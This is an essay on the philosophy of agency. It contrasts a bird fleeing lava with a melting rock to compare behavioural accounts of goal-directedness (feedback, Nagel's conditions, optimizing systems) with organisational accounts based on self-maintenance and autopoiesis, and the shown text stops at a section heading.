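# A fleeing bird and a melting rock: goal-directedness, self-maintenance and computation as criteria for agency

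## The bird, the rock and what has to be explained

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a system that acts rather than just having things happen to it. The word comes from talk about people, who form intentions and carry them out. Biologists and philosophers of biology now also ask whether simpler organisms, down to single cells, are agents, but they have no agreed definition. According to the Quanta Magazine essay *Is Life Just Different?*, some biologists reject the term for every organism except humans, while others consider agency a basic attribute of all life.

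Suppose lava flows down a hillside towards a bird and a rock. The bird flies away and survives, while the rock stays where it is and melts. Most people would say that the bird did something and that something happened to the rock. But the same physical laws govern everything that happens to both, so whatever makes the bird an agent has to be compatible with those laws.

### What the heat does

Lava from Kīlauea, in Hawaii, erupts at about 1,170 °C, according to the United States Geological Survey (USGS) page *How hot is a Hawaiian volcano?* Glowing lava is roughly 1,000 to 1,200 °C when yellow, 800 to 1,000 °C when orange and 600 to 800 °C when red. Basalt flows on gentle slopes typically advance at less than 1 km an hour (USGS, *Lava Flows and their Effects*), so the heat usually arrives gradually.

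Suppose that the rock is a lump of basalt, which is what such lava turns into when it cools. Heat enters through the surface and spreads inwards, and the heat equation describes the spread:

∂T/∂t = α∇²T

Here T is temperature, t is time and α is a constant of the material. The term ∇²T is positive where a point is colder than the average of its immediate surroundings, so the point warms up, and it warms faster when the difference is larger. Ault, Eaton and Richter (1961), in *Lava temperatures in the 1959 Kilauea eruption and cooling lake*, measured temperatures down a hole nearly four metres deep in the crust of a lava lake, five months after the eruption. The measurements agreed with the temperatures calculated from the equation.

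Basalt melts over a range of temperatures. Peck, Wright and Moore (1966), in *Crystallization of tholeiitic basalt in Alae Lava Lake, Hawaii*, followed another lava lake as it solidified. Lava that cooled suddenly from about 1,140 °C contained only 5 per cent crystals. About 65 per cent was still melt at 1,070 °C and about 8 per cent at 980 °C, a share that stayed constant (as glass) below that temperature. A stone that heats up goes through roughly the same stages in reverse. It keeps its shape until about 980 °C, turns to mush, and ends up almost wholly liquid if the lava around it stays above about 1,140 °C. The example therefore requires a thick, hot flow. Ault and colleagues recorded erupting basalt at 1,060 to 1,190 °C, and lava at the cooler end of that range would only partly melt the stone.

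Melting destroys the stone's configuration, the arrangement of parts that makes it the kind of thing it is, but the material remains. Peck and colleagues found little variation in chemical composition across 18 samples, which ranged from fresh pumice to rock that had lain in the lake for over a year.

Heat disrupts a bird's configuration far more easily than a rock's. *Heat tolerance limits of Mediterranean songbirds and their current and future vulnerabilities* gives normal body temperatures for eight kinds of songbird. The great tit has the highest, at 41.65 °C, and the Spanish sparrow the lowest, at 40.85 °C. The highest body temperature at which birds can still function seldom exceeds 46 °C, according to *Extreme hyperthermia tolerance in the world’s most abundant wild bird* (Freeman, Czenze and colleagues, 2020), but the red-billed quelea, an African species, reached 48 °C without apparent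 harm. A typical songbird can therefore warm by about five degrees before it stops functioning, while a basalt stone on a mild day can warm by more than 900 before it melts.

The bird leaves before the flow has used up those five degrees. Light from the glowing front reaches its eyes and radiant heat reaches its skin, nerve cells carry signals to the brain and on to the flight muscles, and the wings beat. The bird's food supplies the energy for the wingbeats. The lava only triggers the flight, whereas it supplies all the energy that melts the rock. Flight also produces heat. *An arctic breeding songbird overheats during intense activity* describes an experiment in which snow buntings warmed up within minutes of taking off and reached body temperatures of 45 °C or more, even when the air was only 9 °C. Snow buntings are adapted to cold, and birds of hot countries may do better, but flight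 still uses up part of the five-degree margin.

### Answers that are too easy

The bird and the rock both obey physical law, including at every step between the bird's eye and its wing, so the bird does not differ from the rock by doing something beyond physics. If lawful causes ruled out action, they would rule it out for people too. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that even determinism, the thesis that earlier states of the world fix all later ones, would not undermine agency. Their argument depends on control, and in particular on how much of a system's direction comes from inside it.

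Responding to the heat does not distinguish the bird from the rock, because the rock also responds by expanding, glowing and softening. *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (Tomasik, 2014), an essay defending the view that every physical system has some kind of consciousness, adds that rocks have a regular structure, absorb and release energy, move when wind or water pushes them hard enough, and even "reproduce" when they split. The last comparison is weak, because a fragment of stone inherits no machinery for making further fragments. Still, "responds to its environment" is broad enough to include the rock, so anyone who wants to exclude it has to say which responses count.

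Perhaps only withdrawals from harm count as agency. *Is there suffering in fundamental physics?*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, compares the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stovetop with the repulsion between two protons that are close together. Described abstractly, both are cases of a certain condition producing a withdrawal, although the essay grants that the machinery behind the hand's movement is astronomically more complex. It seems right to reply that nothing is bad for a proton, so it has no harm to withdraw from. But this reply depends entirely on the word "harm", which needs explaining about as much as "agent" does.

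Escaping the lava isn't enough to make something an agent either, since hot air above the flow can carry a dry leaf out of reach. The leaf lacks the bird's ability to get around obstacles, so if a branch blocks its way, it gets stuck and burns. The bird also differs from the rock in using its own stored energy, but that isn't enough for agency, because a mousetrap also releases stored energy when touched.

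### Two ways of staying the same

The remaining difference is that the bird survives while the rock melts and is no longer a rock, but this outcome depends on the temperature. At 500 °C, the rock would be unchanged and a bird that stayed beside it would die. Below its melting range, the rock keeps its configuration much better than the bird does, and can do so for millions of years.

The rock and the bird last in different ways. The rock has passive stability, because strong bonds hold its crystals in place without any work on its part. The bird depends on self-maintenance, which means that it uses energy and matter from outside to keep its own configuration going. In a sealed box without air, the bird would die within minutes, while the rock would stay the same.

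Measurements of body temperature show birds doing this work. The snow buntings lived outdoors in air that ranged from −15 to 36 °C, and when calm they mostly had body temperatures between 39.9 and 42.6 °C. A stone in the same enclosure would have warmed and cooled with the air. Nilsson, Molokwu and Olsson (2016), in *Body Temperature Regulation in Hot Environments*, explain that an animal in hot surroundings cannot shed its heat passively and has to evaporate water, which uses energy and risks dehydration. The wild birds they caught in central Nigeria in the hot, dry season used less water and energy by letting their body temperature rise. It rose by 0.22 °C for each extra degree in the air, up to 5 °C above normal. Self-maintenance therefore means staying within viability, the range of conditions in which the system can go on existing, and some quantities can vary within that range. *Mechanistic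 insights into avian and chiropteran thermal risk exposure* describes how a bird leaves that range when heat comes in faster than the bird can get rid of it.

The contrast is inexact. A bird's bones and feathers are passively stable and remain after it dies. Some things that few people would call agents also maintain themselves in a sense. A candle flame, for example, melts its own wax and draws in its own air. Quanta Magazine makes a similar point about hurricanes, which, like organisms, are organised states far from equilibrium with matter and energy flowing through them, but seem to have no goals. Requiring self-maintenance would therefore exclude the rock, but a further criterion is needed to exclude the flame.

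### Three questions about the bird

Whether the bird is goal-directed, whether it is an agent and whether it has a mind are three different questions. They are easy to confuse because the answer to all three is yes for a person.

A system is goal-directed if it tends to reach or keep some end state by means that vary with circumstances, as the bird does when it goes round the branch. Whether it is also an agent is a separate question, and "agent" has both a broad and a narrow sense. Alvarez and Hyman, in *Agents and their actions*, start from the broad sense, in which an agent is something or someone that makes things happen. Lava makes rocks melt, so in this sense the lava is an agent and the rock is what it acts on. This use is legitimate in discussions of causation, but it doesn't distinguish the bird from the lava. The dispute about organisms concerns the narrower sense, in which acting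 differs from merely undergoing or transmitting change. A system has mentality if it has mental states of any kind. Consciousness, or felt experience, is one kind, and a creature might have simple beliefs without it.

The people Quanta Magazine interviewed divide along these lines. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, accepts that organisms are goal-directed and explains this by natural selection. He denies that it makes them agents, because he thinks "agency" belongs with intentions, beliefs and deliberation. The biologist Sonia Sultan thinks that organisms in general are agents and that this does not imply conscious desire or intention. She and two colleagues define biological agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology,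 asks whether organisms really are agents or only behave as if they were, and suspects that "agency" is often just a grander name for flexible behaviour.

The disagreement is partly about the word "agent". DiFrisco and Sultan could watch the same bacterium swim towards sugar, agree that it has no conscious wishes, and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. But they also disagree about whether the concept of agency explains anything that the mechanisms don't, and agreeing on what to call the bacterium will not settle that.

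The question about agency may not have a yes-or-no answer. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who defines agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own, warns in the same essay against using definitions to sort everything into agents and non-agents. Babcock and McShea also treat agency as a matter of degree. On their theory, goal-directedness comes from larger structures ("fields") outside the thing they direct. They distinguish this from self-directedness, and they tie the degree of agency to how many such structures a system has inside it and how deeply these nest. On a view like theirs, the bird and the rock could be far apart on one scale with no sharp line between them.

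### Terms and test cases

A norm is a standard by which a state or an act can succeed or fail. If the bird's wing jams, something has gone wrong. It is much harder to say what has gone wrong when basalt melts, unless somebody wanted it to stay solid, and an account of agency should explain this difference. A function is what a part is supposed to do, even if it fails to do it, so a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. A representation is an inner state that is about something and can be inaccurate. A bird that flees from a sheet of orange plastic may have represented fire where there was none.

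Tomasik uses "computation" in a wide sense, for any lawlike transition from input conditions to output conditions, so the melting of the rock counts as a computation. Narrower accounts require a physical system to implement the computation, so that its states correspond to the steps of some procedure. The philosopher David Chalmers and others add two conditions, discussed in a Reducing Suffering essay on how to interpret physical systems as minds: the correspondence must be reliable, and the system must be one that would have followed the procedure's other branches if given different inputs.

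Seven systems make useful tests, because the accounts of agency part ways over them:

- A rock lasts through its bonds alone and does no work to stay as it is.
- A thermostat keeps a room at a temperature that somebody else chose.
- A candle flame keeps itself going but has no parts that sense or steer.
- A bacterium swims towards food without a nervous system.
- A bird senses the lava, flies off by whatever way is open, and maintains itself throughout.
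- A molecular duplicate of the bird, which chance throws together just before the lava arrives, has all of the bird's parts and none of its ancestry.
- A robot that engineers built to avoid heat rolls away as promptly as the bird flies, but it does not grow or repair its own body.

The literature contains five main answers to what sets the bird apart from the rock. The first is based only on behaviour, in that the bird reaches safety from many starting points and by many routes. The second is based on organisation, in that the bird's activity sustains the system that carries it out. The third comes from information theory and concerns how much of a system's information about its surroundings it needs in order to persist. The fourth appeals to natural selection. On this view, the bird's equipment has the function of getting it away from danger because earlier birds with such equipment survived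 and bred. The fifth, held by some philosophers, is that an observer can predict much of where the bird will go by assuming that it wants to avoid the heat, while the same assumption about the rock adds nothing to what the heat equation already predicts.

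## Goal-directedness as a pattern of behaviour

The behavioural account of goal-directedness starts from detours like the bird's flight round the branch. Anything that behaves this way counts as goal-directed, whether or not it is alive or has a mind.

### Negative feedback

The account took shape in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt during the Second World War to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of error correction.

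In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour using only an object's inputs and outputs. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside. Only active behaviour could be purposeful. The melting rock is passive, but so is their example of a soaring bird, because moving air carries it. A bird that escaped the lava by gliding up on the hot air would therefore be passive too, however skilfully it steered. The distinction also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. *The Teleological Mechanism*, a forum post about the paper, asks whether a plant is passive because it gets its energy from the sun or active because it runs on stored energy.

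Purposeful behaviour, in their sense, is behaviour that one can interpret as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. A clock does not qualify, although its maker had a purpose, because there is no final condition towards which it moves. A target-seeking torpedo does qualify. It works by negative feedback, which means that the remaining distance from the goal (the error) controls what the torpedo does next. In the simplest case, each correction is a fixed multiple k of the current error e:

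eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − k·eₙ = (1 − k)·eₙ

If k is 0.5, every correction halves the error. If k is 1.5, the torpedo overshoots each time, but the error still halves. If k is 2.5, each overshoot is one and a half times as large as the last, and the torpedo swings more and more widely and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that fails in this way and compared it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills.

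Feedback also explains goal-directedness without requiring a future event to cause a present one, which is an old worry about goals. The error that steers the torpedo exists now, whether or not the torpedo ever hits anything. The correction does not have to be continuous. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for nerve signals to adjust the movement, so information from the frog can only guide the snake's aim before the strike.

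The fleeing bird fits the description well, since it changes course as the heat and glare change. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, a later defence of the feedback view, Yin argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. On his version, the bird acts to limit the heat it feels, and its distance from the lava matters only because it affects how much heat that is.

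### Nagel's conditions

Negative feedback is one mechanism for reaching a goal, but several philosophers wanted to describe the pattern of behaviour itself in a way that also covered other mechanisms. In 1953, R. B. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity, the ability to reach the same outcome under a range of circumstances. Gerd Sommerhoff had proposed a more elaborate idea, directive correlation, in 1950. An earlier circumstance affects both the surroundings and the system's response, and if it had been different, both would have changed in such a way that the outcome still came about. For the bird, the circumstance could be the direction of the lava. If the lava comes from the east, safety lies to the west and the bird flies west. If it had come from the west, both the safe direction and the bird's flight would have been reversed.

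The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the best-known version. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines its two central notions, plasticity and persistence, and Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes a further requirement that Nagel took over from Sommerhoff and called orthogonality. Put together, they give a test with four steps:

1. Choose a system and an outcome, and list the variables on which the outcome depends.
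2. Check for plasticity: the system reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different causal paths.
3. Check for persistence: when a disturbance within a certain range would otherwise prevent the outcome, the system makes changes that compensate for it.
4. Check for independence: the variables that compensate for one another could have varied separately, so that the value of one at a given moment does not fix the value of the other by physical law alone.

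Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. A heated room with a thermostat is easier to calculate. Suppose that the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. It then settles at

T = T_out + Q/100

where T is the room temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and Q the heater's average output in watts. When it is 10 °C outside, 1,000 watts keep the room at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature falls to 0 °C, the thermostat leaves the heater on for longer, the average output rises to 2,000 watts, and the room stays at 20 °C. The output and the weather are independent, because any output is physically possible in any weather. If someone cuts the wire between the sensor and the heater, the output can stay at 1,000 watts while the room cools to 10 °C. The thermostat therefore passes. Somebody else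 chose the 20 °C, but the origin of a goal plays no part in Nagel's conditions.

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any starting point on the side, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. It therefore has plasticity and persistence, and Nagel added the independence condition to exclude cases of this kind. Near the bottom, the force on the marble is roughly

F = −c·x

where x is the distance from the lowest point and c is a constant. Position alone fixes the force, so there is no second variable that could have failed to compensate.

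A pendulum obeys nearly the same equation for small swings. With friction, it comes to rest hanging straight down no matter where it started, but it fails Nagel's test for the same reason as the marble. Without friction, it never settles, and a push permanently changes the width of its swing, so it does not even have persistence.

If the rock's outcome is staying solid, nothing compensates for the heat, and the rock lasts only until it reaches its melting range. But if the outcome is reaching the temperature of the lava, the rock approaches it from any starting temperature, and warms up again if rain briefly cools it. Only the independence requirement excludes the rock in this second case, because the difference in temperature fixes the flow of heat, just as the marble's position fixes the force on it. The bird meets this requirement because its heading and the position of the branch can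 vary separately, as they do when a bird flies into something.

The account therefore depends heavily on the independence condition, which is not very clear. Okasha calls it "somewhat obscure". Once the thermostat is connected, the room temperature determines whether the heater is on, about as strictly as the marble's position determines the force on it. The variables look independent only if we imagine cutting the wire, and a critic could ask why we may not also imagine flattening the bowl. A defender can reply that the thermostat has a separate part that links the two variables, whereas the slope and gravity produce the force directly. I think this reply is right about the thermostat, but it depends on the system's internal structure, and the account was supposed to rely on behaviour.

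### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* gives a modern version of the same idea that draws on the mathematics of dynamical systems. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if it is perturbed along the way. One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by improving an estimate step by step. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong one. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

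Flint's definition has no independence condition, so a ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system, though a weak one. The ball recovers from changes in position and speed, but a barrier on the slope will stop it. If a robot stands by to lift the ball over barriers, the system of ball, valley and robot can recover from more kinds of interference, which Flint calls a stronger degree of optimization. The marble in the bowl and the pendulum with friction therefore count too. A frictionless pendulum does not, because a push changes its swing permanently, just as Flint's satellite stays in its new orbit after a push. In a working clock, the mechanism restores the pendulum's usual swing after a small knock. Flint allows a repeating cycle to be the target, so this pendulum seems to qualify, although Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that clocks are purposeful.

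A room with a thermostat qualifies easily. It is also retargetable, Flint's term for a system in which a tiny change produces a different target. Turning the dial changes the target temperature, whereas changing where the marble settles would require a differently shaped bowl.

A rock lying on a beach does not qualify, because it stays within the set of configurations in which its parts hold together but does not move into that set from a wider one. The rock in the lava is harder to exclude, because its temperature converges on a single value. Flint's reasoning about the universe as a whole would exclude it, but would exclude the marble too. Flint says the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because the disordered states it is heading for make up almost all the states it could be in. If one counts every possible arrangement of atoms, the same is true of a rock and lava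 at equal temperature. It is also true of the resting marble, since friction turns the marble's energy into heat. Flint's verdict on the ball depends on counting positions in the valley, and someone who counts temperatures in the same way has to include the rock.

The bird is also an awkward case because the definition requires a small target. Nearly any place away from the lava will do, so the target may cover most of the basin. The bird's body temperature fits the definition better, because the bird keeps it near 41 °C over a wide range of air temperatures.

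Another worry is that one could declare whatever a system ends up doing to have been its target. *Defining optimization* discusses this problem of trivial targets and describes it as not a serious threat, although a good definition has to deal with it. Flint's perturbation clause does so in most cases. If someone declares the final arrangement of the billiard balls to be their target, a nudge during the game will refute the claim, because the balls will end up arranged differently.

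### Accepting the falling rock

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, deliberately count the marble as goal-directed, though Nagel tried to exclude it. They agree with Nagel that persistence and plasticity mark goal-directedness, and explain both by the fields that surround and guide a thing. A torpedo homes in on a ship by moving through the sound the ship gives off. Wherever the torpedo strays, the sound still corrects it (persistence), and it can start from anywhere within the sound (plasticity). Babcock and McShea support the claim about guidance with an experiment on dung beetles, which use light from the sky to roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked the view overhead, the beetles could not find their way.

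Gravity is also a field, so a rock falling in a well and a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl are both goal-directed, though only minimally. The biologist Ernst Mayr called processes that reach an end through simple physical laws "teleomatic" and distinguished them from the goal-directed processes of organisms. Babcock and McShea think that leaving teleomatic processes out impoverishes the subject. In their view, living and non-living systems share the same architecture of things within fields but differ in how much of it they have. The ball has one level, as a uniform object in a gravitational field. A beetle has many nested levels, and several such hierarchies side by side.

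Their main argument for this continuity is that anyone who restricts goal-directedness to life has to explain why it appeared exactly when living things arose from non-living matter, some 3.5 to 4 billion years ago. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, one can look for intermediate stages. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, uses the evolution of mineral species as a case study of goal-directedness without life.

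The theory still excludes some things, though not all of the exclusions are secure. McShea and Babcock say that a thrown ball is not goal-directed, because it does not return to its path after a gust of wind. But it does reach the ground from wherever the wind takes it, much as the rock reaches the bottom of the well, so whether it counts seems to depend on which outcome one has in mind. The theory also excludes an old mechanical watch, because it never corrects the time it shows, but includes a watch that takes the time from a phone's signal.

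Field theory also cannot distinguish the bird from the rock by fields alone, because the lava's heat surrounds both and only the bird leaves. Babcock and McShea accept that one has to know a thing's internal mechanisms to tell whether it will behave in a goal-directed way in a given field, and they treat agency separately, as a matter of control from within. Calling the falling rock goal-directed is therefore less drastic than it sounds, but it means that the interesting difference between the rock and the bird is in their degree of goal-directedness.

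One way to measure how goal-directed a system is would be to look at which obstacles it can get past. *The Road to Wanting*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, contrasts an ordinary rolling rock with an imaginary object that keeps changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines on its way down a mountain. The second object would start to look as though it wanted to be lower. A marble rolling down the side of a bowl will get stuck if there is a dent halfway down. A thermostat can get past more obstacles, but not all of them. If its thermometer sticks at 67 °F (about 19 °C), below the point at which the heating comes on, it will keep the heater running however hot the room gets.

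### Goals that are never reached

Suppose that lava surrounds the bird and the smoke is too thick for it to fly over the lava. The bird still flies from one edge to another, and it clearly seems to be trying to get out. But if plasticity means actually reaching the outcome from various starting points, the bird's behaviour isn't plastic, because the bird can't escape. Okasha gives the example of a salmon that swims towards the stream where it hatched, even though the stream has since dried up. Feedback alone can't explain why the salmon's behaviour is goal-directed, because a stream that no longer exists can't send signals.

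A defender could point to past cases in which other salmon reached their streams this way and other birds escaped from fires. This works for goals that similar systems usually reach, but not for a machine that has always overshot its target because its corrections are too strong. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues described such a machine as having a goal. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called accounts with this weakness "trial and success" theories.

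Dropping the requirement of success leads to a different problem, which Israel Scheffler raised in 1963. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its behaviour is compatible with the goal of catching a mouse, but also with that of catching a bird. If the goal doesn't have to be reached, the behaviour doesn't determine which of the two the cat has. The account can't settle this by appealing to the cat's intention, because it was meant to explain goals without relying on intentions.

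Experiments can narrow down the candidate goals. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. In nature, light changes along with other conditions, but artificial lighting can separate them, and Wright took such experiments to show that the plankton's goal is to keep the light level roughly constant. One could test the bird in the same way, with a glowing panel that gives off no heat and then a hot plate that doesn't glow. But these tests concern what the animal would do if things were different, which goes beyond what it has actually done.

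### What the bird would have done

The obvious fix is to define goals by counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened under other conditions. The trapped bird has the goal of escaping because it would have flown through a gap if there had been one. The cat has the goal of catching a mouse because, if one had come out, the cat would have caught it, adjusting its movements as necessary.

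Tugby considers this the best option for anyone who wants to reduce goals to behaviour, and argues that it runs into the same trouble as an older project in philosophy. A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass can have without ever breaking. Philosophers tried to define dispositions by counterfactuals as well (a glass is fragile if it would break when struck), and other philosophers kept finding exceptions. Tugby shows that critics of the behavioural account had already found similar exceptions for goals:

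- In some cases, the test itself removes the property. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a machine that cuts the power as soon as anything touches the wire. Similarly, the cat's owner might offer it salmon at the very moment when the mouse appears, so that the cat loses interest. It was still waiting for a mouse before that.
- In others, the property remains but something outside blocks its effect. Uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, and boron rods can prevent it without changing the uranium. Tugby's parallel is a bird of prey that misses because strange shadows disorientate it.
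- The effect can also occur without the property. David Lewis described a foam dish that isn't fragile, although a man who hates the sound it makes would tear it apart if anyone struck it. A hawk that always wounds its prey and never kills behaves as if wounding were its goal.

Scheffler's cat would chase a mouse, but it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, even though it was not waiting for cream.

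Philosophers have tried to amend the definition to deal with these exceptions. Lewis added the condition that the thing must keep the relevant internal properties for long enough, which handles the salmon but not the shadows. Andrew Woodfield considered adding that no obstacles are present. But nobody could list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no definition can work. Philosophers have also struggled to define fragility, yet glasses are fragile. The difficulties count much more against reducing goals to behaviour than against the idea that the bird has a goal.

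Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a power, a real property directed at its effect whether or not the effect ever occurs. A system can then be goal-directed even if it never reaches its goal, just as a sugar lump that never gets wet is still soluble. But basalt has the power to melt, and Tugby acknowledges that with a low enough threshold all powers might count as goal-directed. Separating the bird from the rock therefore still requires plasticity and persistence, now as features of a particular kind of power. Tugby also grants that it is unclear whether a power can be directed at something impossible.

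Okasha is more sceptical. He thinks the behavioural account has "arguably failed", mainly because a system's behaviour doesn't settle what its goal is. He also doubts that the behaviour is what goal-directed cases have in common. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its stream by very different processes, and understanding one doesn't help us understand the others. Nearly everyone counts human action as goal-directed, but it also fits the pattern badly, because people often change their goals or give up.

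Okasha expects any feature common to goal-directed systems to lie inside them. He thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour, for instance because the system compares the represented goal with its actual state and acts on the difference. Such a representation need not be conscious. Tugby objects that very simple goal-directed systems can hardly contain representations, and Okasha is unsure whether the idea covers a developing embryo. If the cases share no such feature, Okasha thinks we should conclude that they do not form a natural kind, and that people may be projecting goals onto processes that merely remind them of their own. If goal-directedness does require an inner representation, the bird's flight path is at best evidence of a goal, and one would have to study its brain to find out whether anything there represents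 a place of safety.

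## Organisms that maintain themselves

Below its melting range, the rock lasts without doing anything, while the bird has to maintain itself. On the organisational account of agency, this difference makes the bird an agent. The bird's activity can succeed or fail because the bird's existence depends on it. Flying away from the lava succeeds because it preserves the bird doing the flying. The rock does not fail when it melts, because no activity of its own was keeping it solid.

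### From Kant to autopoiesis

In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) traces the idea that organisms maintain themselves to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant observed that the parts of an "organized being" produce and support one another, so that each is both a means and an end. A bird's lungs supply its heart with oxygen, and its heart supplies its lungs with blood. The parts of a watch also work together, but they do not make or repair one another. Kant thought that mechanics could not explain this mutual production, and that people therefore have to treat organisms as if they had purposes, without being able to say exactly why.

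The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Jonas linked purpose to metabolism, the chemical activity by which organisms use matter and energy. He wrote that the intrinsic goal of metabolism is "to be". *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes a passage in which he contrasts the "mere inertial persistence of a substance" with the existence of an organism, which lasts only if the organism keeps doing certain things. The rock persists in the first way and the bird in the second.

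In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, which means self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes, and that separates itself as a unit from its surroundings. Their model case is the cell, whose reactions make both the enzymes that speed up those reactions and the molecules of its membrane. The membrane holds the chemicals together, and without it most of the reactions would stop.

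In their theory of autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela called living systems "purposeless" and held that purposes belong only to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind. In an article with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death, he argued that life is intrinsically purposive. García-Valdecasas reports some consensus that this broke with the original theory.

It is also unclear how much chemistry the definition covers. Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. This set of molecules regenerates itself, but few people would say that it acts. Maturana and Varela excluded it because an external container, such as a test tube, has to hold the molecules together. García-Valdecasas finds the exclusion somewhat arbitrary, since Varela also held that a definition of life should describe processes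 and not the materials that go into them. But making a membrane is also a process, and the three molecules do not carry it out.

### Constraints that maintain one another

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed a more precise version of self-production. They define a constraint as a structure that channels a process and remains intact through it. A blood vessel guides the blood, and an enzyme speeds up one reaction among many. Over longer periods these structures wear out, and in an organism other constraints rebuild them. The heart and vessels direct blood to the tissues, the blood delivers oxygen and nutrients, and the cells use these to repair the heart and vessels.

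Moreno and Mossio call this arrangement closure of constraints. Each constraint depends on others and helps to maintain others, so it maintains itself only indirectly, by helping to maintain the whole organism. The organism still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. The bird, for example, needs food and air.

Moreno and Mossio use closure to explain functions. The heart still exists partly because it pumps blood, since the body would stop maintaining it if it didn't. Pumping is therefore its function. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add that the rest of the body determines how fast a part should work. Someone who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster than someone who has been breathing normally. The standard changes with the state of the system, and no observer has to set it.

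García-Valdecasas objects that this only shows that one thing is necessary for another. Hearts are also necessary for heart attacks, but causing heart attacks is not their function. Moreno and Mossio can answer this example, because heart attacks do nothing to maintain the heart. A deeper version of the objection is that the bird ceases to exist if its heart stops, but it is not obvious why this should count as a failure rather than just something that happens. García-Valdecasas thinks that a process has a purpose only if it takes place for the good of some individual, and that closure alone does not supply such a beneficiary.

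A defender of the account could reply that the bird's continued existence is not an arbitrary standard. Anyone can pick a state of the rock and call it success, but the bird's own activity produces its continued existence, which explains why the standard belongs to the bird. This does not show that the bird's survival is good in any further sense, but the account probably does not need to show that.

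### From the candle flame to the bacterium

The philosopher Mark Bickhard used a candle flame to distinguish two levels of self-maintenance. The flame helps produce the conditions it depends on by melting wax and drawing in air. But it has no other way to keep itself going, so when the wax runs low, it burns in the same way until it goes out.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* mostly keeps going straight while it swims towards more sugar. When the concentration falls, it more often stops, tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Bickhard used the term "recursive self-maintenance" for this ability to switch between ways of maintaining oneself as conditions change. Switching also makes mistakes possible. If a molecule that the bacterium cannot digest triggers the same receptors as food, the bacterium will swim towards it and gain nothing. The flame cannot make such mistakes, because it does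 not select what to do in response to signs of its surroundings.

Some defenders of closure are less strict. García-Valdecasas notes that Mossio and his colleague Leonardo Bich accept, somewhat reluctantly, that a structure like a flame might have minimal self-determination. If so, the flame would be doing a simple version of what the bird does, but without the bird's ability to switch.

### Viability as a region

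Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a system either continues to produce itself or does not. A bird at 41 °C and a bird at 45 °C are both alive, but the hotter one is in much more danger. Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced adaptivity in 2005 to account for such differences. An adaptive system responds to how close it is to the limits of what it can survive and to whether its present tendencies are taking it towards them, and it changes the tendencies that are.

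One can picture this by treating each state of the bird as a point in a space, with coordinates for body temperature, water, energy reserves and so on. The viable region contains the states in which the bird can go on living. Consider temperature alone, with a normal value of 41 °C and an upper limit of 46 °C, as for a typical songbird. If the bird's temperature T is rising at a steady r degrees per minute, the time it has left in minutes is

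t = (46 − T)/r

A bird that warms by half a degree per minute reaches its limit of 46 °C in ten minutes if it starts at 41 °C, and in four if it starts at 44 °C. If panting halves the rate, the remaining time doubles. But panting also uses water, which moves the bird towards another edge of the region. If the heat of flight adds two degrees, the bird has to take off before it reaches 44 °C. A bird that waited until it reached the limit would die in the air, so it has to respond to T and r, or to signs of them such as the glare of the lava.

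The rock also has a limit, at about 980 °C, and one could calculate the time it has left in the same way, but no part of the rock responds to how much time is left.

The region has no simple shape, and a bird can often stay inside it by letting one quantity move closer to its limit to protect another, as the birds in Nigeria did when they saved water by warming up. Several theorists have since used such regions to calculate how much information a system needs to survive.

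### Deacon's autogen

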